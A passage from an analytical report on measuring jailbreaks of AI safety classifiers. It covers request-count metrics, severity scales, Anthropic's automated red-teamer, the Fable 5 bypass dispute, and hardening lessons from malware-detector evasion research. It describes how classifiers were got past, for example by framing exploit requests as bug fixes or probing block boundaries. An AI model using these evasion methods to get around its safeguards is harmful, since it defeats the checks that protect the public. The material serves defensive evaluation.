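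Testers can also report how much effort a success takes. One measure is the median, the number of requests by which half of all sessions have succeeded. Anthropic used it to compare versions of the classifiers that protect its models' hidden reasoning. If each request has a constant 1% chance of success, the median is 69. Unlike the average, the median can be known even when some sessions give up before succeeding. For example, if three of five sessions succeed after 40, 90 and 300 requests and the other two give up after 1,000, the median is 300. If fewer than half succeed within 1,000 requests, the tester can still report that the median is above 1,000.

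This measure doesn't show how quickly the luckiest sessions succeed, which matters most if attackers run many sessions at once. With the same 1% chance, about a tenth of sessions succeed within 11 requests. A defender should also report how soon the first tenth of sessions succeed. The result also depends on the definition of success. Anthropic scored each leak by how complete it was and counted only those above a set threshold, so a higher threshold would have made the same classifiers look harder to beat.

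Attacks use time and tokens as well as requests. In GreyZone, the services PyRIT and Dreadnode each had 35 confirmed successes. Dreadnode was faster, averaging 68 seconds per run compared with 120, but PyRIT used fewer tokens, about 12,000 per run compared with 18,000. A third service, DeepTeam, had a success rate only four percentage points lower than theirs, but used about 92,000 tokens per success, nearly twice PyRIT's 48,000. Which attacker is most efficient therefore depends on whether time or computing is scarcer.

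### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Success rates and costs don't measure how harmful each success is. Anthropic says a safety evaluation should include the severity of the potential harm. That severity depends partly on how much less capable the model becomes when an attacker disguises a request.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. They compared the model's accuracy with and without each jailbreak on five multiple-choice science tests, mainly in biology. Because a real attacker would look for the best way to ask, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result for each jailbreak and test.

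Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost only 7.7%, or 7.1 points. This is partly because weaker models often fail to work out what a disguised question means, while stronger models understand it and answer normally. The strongest automated attack in the study evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on at least 92% of test prompts, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under that attack.

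Two attacks had reduced the older Opus 4's accuracy far more, but that was on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of the five tests Zhu and colleagues used. Across all their models, jailbroken models lost 21.8% of their normal accuracy on GPQA Diamond but only 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. The team concludes that developers of frontier models should not count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

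That is a sensible warning, but the evidence is better for answering questions than for carrying out long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost an average of 40% on an agentic task. Multiple-choice tests can also hide some of the damage, since a model that understood nothing would still guess about a quarter of four-option questions correctly. But these tests have known answers, so no judge has to decide whether a reply is good. A defender can apply a newly found evasion to harmless exam questions and measure how much ability the target keeps, without producing anything dangerous.

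### Grading severity

A simple way to grade jailbreaks is as minor, narrow or universal. A minor jailbreak unblocks only mildly undesirable behaviour. A narrow one gets seriously harmful help with only one or a few tasks. A universal one works on a whole class of requests.

Universal jailbreaks are more dangerous than narrow ones partly because serious harm often takes several steps. If an attacker needs help with eight steps and has a separate narrow jailbreak for each, and each jailbreak works half the time, all eight will work together only once in 256 attempts. A single technique that works on every step removes much of that difficulty.

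But a test that counts only universal jailbreaks discards useful information. When Anthropic announced that nobody had got answers to all ten questions in its first classifier challenge, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He was right about repairs, since a developer who knows that a classifier fails on only two questions can still fix it. Anthropic's later tests recorded partial successes as high-risk finds.

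Anthropic has since drafted a finer scale for cybersecurity, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Output that needs an expert to separate good results from bad scores lower.
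- **Breadth:** how many different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

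If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which the grader can then raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include the developer having no quick fix, or the jailbreak having exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. This rule prevents a developer from downgrading an inconvenient find, but it also makes any overestimate in the scoring permanent.

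Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the vulnerability at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

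Measuring severity against existing tools prevents alarm over output that attackers can easily get elsewhere. The same issue arose in the dispute over a reported Fable 5 bypass. In an article quoted by Willison (2026), a security expert called the reported bypass "the model working as intended". But measuring severity this way makes levels hard to compare over time, because a falling average could mean that the classifiers have improved, or only that other companies' models can now produce similar output.

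The discoverability score does not suit automated search very well. Under the draft, a technique can score zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Nearly everything a defender finds in its own search is secret at first, so it could score zero even if the search found it within an hour. An attacker with a similar program might find it just as quickly. A better measure for these evasions would be the number of requests the search needed, adjusted for any advantages the defender had, such as access to the classifier's scores.

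## Whether searched evasions predict real attacks on AI systems

An automated search can find hundreds of severe evasions that no attacker would use and still miss one that attackers use every day. How much a defender should rely on the search depends on how well the evasions it finds predict real attacks, and "predict" can mean at least three things.

### Coverage, relevance and ranking

Coverage is the share of real attack families that the search found before attackers did. Relevance is the share of the search's finds that attackers use. Ranking is whether a classifier that does better than another against the search also does better in live use.

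Suppose the publisher's search found eight attack families before the readers' forum opened. Over the first year, readers tried ten families, including six that the search had found. Coverage would be 60% (six of the ten families readers tried) and relevance would be 75% (six of the eight families the search found). To check the ranking, the publisher would need at least two versions of the filter. It would compare how many queries the search needed to get past each version with how often readers' spoilers got past it.

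A search can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A search that tried every possible post would have perfect coverage but low relevance, and the publisher could spend a long time fixing weaknesses that nobody was going to exploit. A search might also rank two filters correctly even if its tricks looked nothing like the readers', because a filter that is better at identifying what posts mean should stop more of both.

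Counting families gives a trick that one reader tried once the same weight as a trick behind half of the year's spoilers. If the four families that the search missed accounted for 90% of the spoilers that got through, the search would have found the families behind only 10% of them, despite its 60% coverage. A defender who knows how common or harmful each family is should weight them accordingly.

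### The selection problem

Before release, defenders try to block the evasions they find. If they succeed, attackers can't use those evasions, so their absence from recorded attacks doesn't show that the search was wrong to report them.

This can make a good search look useless. In the publisher's case, the search found six of the ten families that readers later tried. If the publisher had closed five of those six before the forum opened, readers' successful spoilers would have come from the one family left open and the four that the search missed. Someone who studied only those spoilers would conclude that the search had found one family in five. If the publisher had closed all six, the search would seem to have found none.

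The publisher can correct for this by counting blocked posts too, since a reader who tries a trick the new filter blocks still leaves a post in the log. This is less effective once readers learn that the trick fails and stop trying it. The publisher could also run the year's posts through the old filter offline to see which would have got through. But readers wrote those posts while the new filter was in place, so the test leaves out whatever they would have done differently under the old one.

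Anthropic says government testers found holes in its classifiers both before and after deployment. Real attackers could have used the holes found after deployment while they were open, but not any that Anthropic closed before deployment.

A defender can count only the attacks it notices, which also distorts the record. If the publisher looks for spoilers with a detector trained on those the search found, it will tend to notice similar ones, and the search's coverage will look better than it is.

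### How many human strategies Anvil found

The most direct evidence on coverage comes from Anvil, Anthropic's agent-run search. 智东西 reports that Anthropic sampled attack records from Anvil and from human testers, had Claude describe the strategies in them, and grouped those strategies into 54 clusters.

| Who used the strategy | Clusters | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score in 21 |
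| Only people | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
| Only Anvil | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

People used 48 of the strategies and Anvil used 36. They had 30 in common, which is 62.5% of the human strategies and 83% of Anvil's.

The 18 strategies that only people used had a low median score of 0.38, which suggests that Anvil mostly missed weaker strategies. If so, weighting by severity would raise its coverage. But a few of the 18 could still be very strong. The scores also depend on who carried out the strategy. Anvil did better than people on most of the strategies they shared, so some of the 18 might have scored higher if Anvil had tried them.

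The percentage is uncertain. Even if the 48 clusters were a random sample of everything people might try, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 48% to 75%. The percentage also depends on how finely Claude divided the strategies. The overlap between Anvil and the testers would probably have been complete with only two very broad clusters, and almost zero if every change of wording had counted as a new strategy. Because the comparison used samples, a strategy found on only one side could also appear in the other side's unread records.

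The comparison also does not show that Anvil found the shared strategies first or by itself, since its starting ideas may have come from earlier human attacks. A better test of prediction would record the date of each discovery and exclude any strategy the researchers had suggested.

Most importantly, the people in this comparison were paid testers, not criminals. Bounty testers work with the company's permission on questions the company has chosen, and a more severe jailbreak is a better result for them. A criminal has a particular purpose, can stop once the model has been useful enough, and may find it easier to switch to another model than to beat a classifier. The 62.5% therefore measures coverage of what Anthropic's testers did, and nobody has published the equivalent figure for criminals.

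### Leaks of hidden reasoning in live traffic

Anthropic has compared search with real use in one area, the extraction of its models' hidden reasoning, because people attempt it often enough for the company to measure how often they succeed. 智东西 describes three measures that Anthropic tracked as it improved its safeguards: a static test, Anvil's adaptive attacks, and the success rate of extraction in real requests to its service.

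| Measure reported by 智东西 | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Static test: attacks missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Anvil: requests until half of sessions succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Anvil: requests until half of sessions succeed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Live traffic: success rate, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Live traffic: success rate, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Every measure improved, so the later safeguards did better than the earlier ones in both the search and live use. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable 5.1 is the only model with both Anvil counts and live rates. The other Anvil counts are for Opus 5.5, while the other live rates are for Opus 5. With only one pair of versions to compare, guessing would give the right order half the time.

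Anthropic made several other improvements to its defences over the same period, so it cautions that it can't credit the whole fall in live success to Anvil. Two measures of a steadily improving system will usually move in the same direction, whether or not one reliably predicts the other.

The changes were more consistent in direction than in size. Misses in the static test fell by a factor of nearly 80, while Anvil needed about three times as many requests and live success on Opus 5 fell by slightly more than half. A defender who looked only at the static test would therefore have been far too optimistic about Opus 5.

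The fall to zero on Fable 5.1 is harder to explain from Anvil's results. If every request had the same chance of success, someone who sent 500 requests would have succeeded 24% of the time against the earlier safeguards and still 9% against the later ones.

One possible explanation is that most real users repeat attacks that already work instead of searching for new ones. Anvil's count measures the effort needed for a first success, but someone who already has a working prompt can send it thousands of times. A repair that breaks one popular prompt could therefore lower the live rate almost immediately. The static test, which replays fixed attacks, would be a better model of such users than Anvil is. For Fable 5.1, the static figures (31.5% and 0.4%) are close to the live ones (33.8% and 0%), but this could be a coincidence, and Opus 5 doesn't fit the pattern.

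A success rate of 0% also means little without the number of attempts. If all 30 attempts failed, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, while 3,000 failures without a success would rule out anything much above 0.1%. The measured rate can even fall while the true rate rises, if attackers switch to a method that the operator doesn't recognize as extraction.

Anthropic could make this comparison only because attempts to extract reasoning are common. A defender needs about 2,300 real attempts against each version of a classifier to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% success rate from a 1% rate. Serious attempts to get help with biological weapons are presumably much rarer, so defenders are unlikely to be able to make a similar comparison there, where they most want one.

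### The Fable 5 episode

The best-known bypass of a deployed classifier came to light within days of Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, which followed thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic also released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners that day. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, who manages product for Anthropic's research, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to divert fewer harmless requests over time.

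SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed almost immediately to have jailbroken Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and said they came from a method that used several AI agents. Anthropic replied that Pliny had talked the model out of refusing but had not bypassed the separate classifiers. According to the company, some of the answers did not come from Fable 5, and the others contained only public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards.

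The second claim, from researchers at Amazon, had much larger consequences. They reported that they could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government learned of the report. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

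Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the directive the day it was issued. The government's letter had not explained its concern in detail. Anthropic understood the jailbreak to be essentially a request for the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that a standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

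Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30, after examining the evidence with the government and Amazon. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique reached into the safety margin but did not unlock anything that only a model as strong as Mythos could do.

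Outside opinion partly supported Anthropic. Willison quoted one assessment that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic also showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who said the company was not paying her.

Anthropic's published rules make the case less clear-cut than its statements suggest. For Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic lists finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk dual use, which the classifiers often allow, and developing exploits as high-risk dual use, which they should block. The exploit code was therefore the kind of output the classifiers were supposed to block, even though it gave an attacker nothing new.

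The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous, but it does not show what else the technique could do. A government might reasonably have worried, for instance, that someone would use it on a codebase whose flaws no weaker model could find. Testers would have to run the same technique on harder targets and compare Fable 5 with other models there to assess that risk.

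The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic adds that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

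That figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how long someone would need to find a variation that works. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic later relaxed its restrictions somewhat. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the newer model allows some vulnerability discovery, close to what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5 by bypassing its safeguards.

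### What testing before the release had covered

Fable 5 had gone through a lot of testing. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarizes the results from its system card.

| Tester | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Mostly simple offensive tasks, with up to 400 turns each | 5.4% succeeded, compared with 56.6% on Opus 4.8 |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak and two narrow ones |
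| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours of trying to create ransomware, using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | No success |
| Unnamed partner | 30 public jailbreak techniques, one request at a time | No harmful request answered |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days against an earlier version of the safeguards on Opus 4.8 | Exploited one Firefox vulnerability |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two days against the final version | A jailbreak for vulnerability questions, later extended to tasks with several steps |

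The British institute's result was the closest to Amazon's. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, though they did not complete any long attack. So Anthropic knew before the release that people could get the kind of help from Fable 5 that Amazon later reported.

The method was probably not anticipated, because in most of the tests in the table, testers started with something an attacker would want, such as ransomware, and looked for a way to disguise it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers asked for something a defender would want and got a result that an attacker might also use. A search that starts from harmful requests and rewords them is unlikely to produce a plain request to fix some code.

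Even if a search had found the attempt, it might have discarded the result. A judge that measures harm against what weaker models can do would have scored the attempt near zero. That score would have been correct if Anthropic is right about the severity, yet the attempt still led to two models being shut down for more than two weeks. Defenders who want warning of such episodes need to keep a separate list of cases that look bad, whatever score the judge gives them.

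Amazon's researchers were not attackers either. The episode shows that one group of skilled testers can find what others missed, but it provides almost no evidence about how criminals work.

### What people do outside a search

The best record of human jailbreaks still comes from organized contests. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by the bug bounty company HackerOne, gives more detail on Anthropic's eight-question public challenge from 2025. HackerOne counted more than 300,000 chat interactions, or nearly 900 per participant, and the four winning teams shared $55,000.

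HackerOne classified one of the four winning entries as a single universal jailbreak, one as a borderline universal jailbreak, and two as collections of separate jailbreaks. A search only for universal jailbreaks would therefore have missed the approach that half of the winners took.

Jailbreaks shared online are easier to study because anyone can collect and replay them. The unnamed partner tried 30 public techniques on Fable 5, and all of them failed. This result is useful because far more people can copy a technique than invent one. But developers also read these posts and can train against the techniques in them. Public collections are therefore likely to contain many techniques that no longer work, and they may never include the most valuable ones that do.

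For criminals, the evidence comes mainly from developers' own investigations. According to Anthropic's *Security* page, the company's September 2026 misuse report presents case studies of operations that its threat intelligence team disrupted over the previous eight months. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the report's main finding, that AI-assisted attacks have spread well beyond state groups and that criminals and hacktivists now run similar campaigns. The paper also describes a 2025 case in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organizations, with the model carrying out most of the operation by itself.

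Case studies like these show that serious misuse happens, but they are a poor basis for calculating coverage. They include only the operations that the company noticed and chose to publish. Some of these may involve no evasion, since attackers can also use translation, debugging and other help that no classifier was supposed to block. To compare such cases with a search, investigators would have to report which requests should have been blocked, how the attackers got them through, and whether the search had already found that method.

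Zhang and colleagues' work shows how much the record of misuse depends on the detector. Their method, self-assessment, adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking the model to judge whether the conversation is harmful. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

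A discovery like that can suddenly change a coverage figure. If the publisher used a new detector and found that readers had been using five more families, none of which the search had found, coverage would drop from 60% to 40% even though the search and the readers' behaviour had not changed. Any estimate of real-world coverage therefore applies only to the misuse detected so far.

A search for evasions can miss failures that attackers could exploit without evading a classifier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were not running on exchanges with contractors. Someone with access to that channel would not have needed to evade them. A search against the classifiers could have run for all 11 months without finding the gap, because it would have sent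 its requests to a system where they were switched on.

### The case for prediction and the case against

The best reason to expect search to predict real attacks is that attackers and defenders probe the same classifier. If it handles some kind of request badly, either a person or a program can find the weakness, and people had used five of the six strategies in Anvil's sample. Attackers are also beginning to automate. Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents, and the attackers in the 2025 espionage case left most of the work to one. As more attackers do this, their attempts should look more like those of a defender's search. The live figures for hidden reasoning fit this view, since attempts to extract it succeeded less often as extraction became harder for Anvil.

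The best reason to doubt that searched evasions predict real attacks is that attackers have a different goal. A search has to get a severe answer to a fixed question from a fixed model, while an attacker wants a result and may be able to get it from a different model, with an innocent-looking request, or through a channel that has no classifier. Even people trying to beat the same kind of safeguards that Anvil targeted used 18 strategies absent from Anvil's sample.

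Attackers also can't always repeat the steps of an automated search. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, more than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find the boundary between what the classifier blocked and what it allowed. An outsider who did this might lose their account before finding some of the weaknesses that Anvil found.

Searched evasions are more convincing as a way to rank classifiers than as a guide to the range of real attacks. If a strong search needs three times as much effort to evade one classifier as another, a defender has good reason to prefer the first, even though the live evidence so far comes from one company and one kind of misuse. There is much less reason to treat the families of evasions that a search has found as a fair sample of what criminals will try. The relevance of any particular evasion is least certain, because if nobody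 has used it, attackers may not have wanted it or the defender may have blocked it in time.

A company could collect better evidence without leaving known weaknesses unfixed. Before each release, it could give an outside evaluator a dated list of the attack families its search had found. A year later, people who had not seen the list could sort the attempted attacks in live traffic, including blocked ones, into families, and the evaluator could compare those families with the list.

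## What malware detection shows about hardening against searched evasions

Developers of malware detectors faced searched evasions years before chatbots had safety classifiers. Their classifiers scored over 99% on test files, but attackers could keep altering a malicious file until a classifier let it through, and researchers wrote programs to automate this. The obvious response is hardening, which means retraining the classifier on the evasions that a search has found. The five studies that this section relies on most date from 2016 to 2022, so their scores are no guide to current detectors. Their main experiment, which hardens a detector on one kind of attack and then attacks it with another, is still useful.

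### Evolving files that still work

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) used genetic programming to alter malicious PDF files until two classifiers labelled them harmless. Genetic programming is a form of evolutionary search that suits tree structures, and a PDF file is a tree of objects such as pages and images. Each mutation deleted an object, inserted one from a harmless document, or replaced an object with one from a harmless document. The search kept 48 variants of a file per generation and stopped after 20 generations if it had not succeeded.

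A mutation can easily break the malicious code and make the file harmless. The program therefore opened every variant in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer with a PDF reader) and compared its network activity with the original file's. A variant that no longer behaved like the original got the lowest possible fitness. For the rest, fitness depended on the classifier's score.

One target, PDFrate, classified files mainly by their metadata and by the number and position of their objects. The other, Hidost, classified them by how their objects were connected, and its developers had designed it to resist evasion. Xu and colleagues reported evading both classifiers for all 500 files they tried. On one desktop computer, the search took less than six days against PDFrate and about two against Hidost. Running files in the sandbox took up most of that time.

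Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) later found, in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, that a bug had made the program test Hidost on the wrong features. With the bug fixed, Hidost withstood the search on 16% of test files instead of none. This is still a poor result, given that Hidost's developers had reported that it missed only 30 of 5,000 malicious files under the strongest disguise they could think of.

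Both classifiers had learned the habits of malware authors rather than features that malware needs to work. The malicious files in the training data often lacked ordinary contents that their authors had no reason to include, so the classifiers treated the absence of those contents as a warning sign. An attacker can remove that sign by adding the missing contents.

For 388 of the 500 files, variants that had evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, while variants that had evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files. The bug makes both figures uncertain, but Xu and colleagues plausibly explain the gap. Changing a file's structure also changes the counts that PDFrate used, but changing the counts can leave the structure that Hidost used almost untouched. Transfer therefore depended on the features each classifier used rather than on which classifier was harder to evade, since Hidost was the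 quicker of the two to evade.

### Changing the numbers and changing the file

A detector turns each file into a list of features, and an attack can search much faster by altering the list directly instead of the file. The publisher's forum filter also turns each post into a list of features. A post that names the gardener, uses the word "killer" and mentions the colonel scores 9. An attack on the list can switch off "names the gardener" and switch on "asks a question", which lowers the score to 4, low enough to pass the filter. But a post with those features no longer tells anyone who the killer is.

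Other changes to a list of features describe things that can't exist. A detector for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, might record the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes. An attack that alters only the total describes traffic that no computer could send. An attacker also can't simply convert an altered list back into a file, because extracting features from a program usually loses information, as *REPLICANT* (2026) explains.

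Tong and colleagues call an attack realizable if someone could carry it out with a working file. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) call such attacks realistic. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, they measured how much longer these attacks take to produce than unrealistic ones. Altering only the features of one piece of Windows malware took 0.002 seconds. Producing a working altered file took 45 seconds, about 22,000 times as long. Hardening needs many examples, so a defender would save a lot of time if unrealistic ones were enough.

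### Where cheap attacks were good enough

Tong and colleagues tested this on two versions of Hidost and two of PDFrate. They hardened each detector in rounds, each time attacking it, adding the evasions to the training data and retraining it. They hardened one set of detectors with altered features and another with working files from the genetic search. They then ran the genetic search against all of them, using 100 malicious files they had held back.

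| Detector tested by Tong and colleagues | Files that withstood the search before hardening | After hardening on altered features | After hardening on working files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 2013 version | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost, later version | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFrate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFrate, yes/no features | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Hardening with altered features was enough for PDFrate but left Hidost vulnerable to about a third of the attacks. To the team's surprise, recording only whether a feature was present, instead of its value, made PDFrate immune to this search without any hardening (last row), perhaps because the search had mostly changed the number of objects of each kind in a file.

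Hardening the 2013 version of Hidost on working files took ten rounds of retraining. The search began to fail noticeably only after the sixth round, so a defender who stopped after one would have gained little.

After hardening on altered features, the later Hidost and the numerical PDFrate also caught clearly fewer ordinary malicious files at false-positive rates below about 1%, a drawback the table does not show. This matters for safety classifiers, which have to work at rates far below that.

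Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same question about text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. For text, the attack that took little computation introduced typing errors, and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. The figures below are the share of realistic attacks that each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Task tested by Dyrmishi and colleagues | No hardening | Hardened on cheap attacks | Hardened on realistic attacks |
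|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News articles | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (hardest of three sets) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware (best of three cheap attacks) | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Hardening against low-compute attacks gave complete protection for botnet traffic detection and almost none for malware detection. For text, it achieved between 12% and 31% of the improvement from hardening against realistic attacks. Using four times as many low-compute examples made no useful difference for text or malware, so more compute would not have closed the gap.

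Hardening with a low-compute attack helped when the attack moved examples in about the same direction as the realistic attack, and about as far. Whether the examples could exist in practice didn't determine whether they helped. None of the low-compute botnet examples followed the rules of network traffic, yet hardening on them worked perfectly. One of the low-compute malware attacks followed every rule the team had written down, but hardening with it didn't help at all. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the botnet attacks scored 0.88 to 0.97 and the text attacks about 0.9, but the malware attacks scored only 0.39. The realistic malware attack also moved files much further from where they started.

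Before hardening a classifier, a defender can check whether easily generated attacks resemble realistic ones, but needs some realistic attacks for the comparison. If the two kinds are similar enough, the defender can use the easily generated attacks to get the number of examples that hardening needs.

### Hardening against a single search

In both tables, where hardening on working files looks safer, the detectors were tested against the same attack used in training. Tong and colleagues also tried five other attacks. One used a neural network to choose harmless-looking features to add, and it succeeded every time against most of the detectors hardened on the genetic search. Another hid malicious code inside harmless files, instead of disguising malicious ones, and also evaded those detectors in most cases, so the detectors had learned to stop only the genetic search.

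Detectors hardened on altered features did better against the new attacks once the team stopped the simulated attack from changing conserved features, which are those an attacker can't change without breaking the malicious code. Only eight of the older Hidost's 6,087 features were conserved. Protecting these features from the simulated attack raised robustness to the genetic search from 62% to 87% for the older version and from 70% to 100% for the later one. The PDFrate version with yes/no features was 98% robust to an attack that the team had written to hide that detector's conserved features.

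Conserved features alone make a poor detector. A classifier that used only the eight conserved features missed 11% of ordinary malicious files and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones. Conserved features are also hard to find from data alone. When a standard statistical method picked the eight most useful features, only three were conserved, because the features that best separate past malware from harmless files are often the easiest to change.

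Part of this result makes the features-only approach look better than it is. The neural-network attack never produced actual PDF files, so it resembled the kind of attack those detectors had trained on. The attack that hid code in harmless files used working files and exploited parts of a document that Hidost didn't record. Tong and colleagues suspect that detectors based on structure may be inherently difficult to harden.

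Dyrmishi and colleagues found that hardening text classifiers against one synonym-replacing program protected them about as well against a second. This doesn't contradict the finding about new attacks, because the two programs belonged to the same attack family. Together, the two studies suggest that hardening carries over well within a family and unreliably beyond it.

Recent work hasn't settled whether adversarial training, or training on attacks, makes malware detectors robust. *REPLICANT* still counts it among the few defences with consistent experimental support. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studied detectors that keep adapting to new malware. It found that adversarial training on their original data was essential against altered features, but brought only marginal gains against altered program files and badly hurt ordinary detection. It concludes that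 training methods developed for attacks on images don't carry over to malware.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues for better features as well as better training. It favours monotonic models, in which adding something to a file can never make it look safer. The publisher's filter is not monotonic, because asking a question or chatting about the weather lowers a post's score. If neither lowered the score, the post that names the gardener and mentions the colonel would score 6 instead of 4, and the filter would block it. The post that hints at his muddy boots would score 3 instead of 1 and still get through.

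### What real attackers did

All these attacks came from researchers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what criminals do. The title refers to white-box attacks, which use a model's internals to calculate what to change. The team read about 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022, stopping when they had found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

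The team acknowledges that it can't be certain how those pages were made. The sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any evasion good enough for the detector to pass with high confidence.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook fights spam. The classifier that reads a post is the last of four layers. The others look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity. An attacker who sends thousands of variants is likely to trigger the first layer, and usually can't tell which layer caught them. A search that queries only the last classifier therefore skips most of the layers a spammer has to get past.

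Query counts can also be a misleading measure of the effort behind an attack. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, four teams succeeded completely. The winning team of two used 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see how their rivals did. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The fourth-placed team used 9,982, apparently because it automated the work. The winners used the fewest queries but probably put in the most human effort.

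*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument about simple attackers for systems that detect network intrusions, without much new evidence. The argument is mainly that criminals have no reason to run an elaborate search if a blurred logo works, but that could change as AI agents make such searches easy. For now, a defender who hardens a classifier only against evasions found by a sophisticated search risks missing the crude tricks that people use.

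### When the malware changes

Malware detectors get worse with time even when nobody has targeted them, and a common way of testing hides this. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two well-known detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that get flagged. A perfect detector scores 1.

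| Test by Pendlebury and colleagues | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Apps from all three years divided at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts members of the same family into both the training and the test data, so the detector is tested on variants of files it was trained on. It also trains the detector on malware that appeared after some of the test files.

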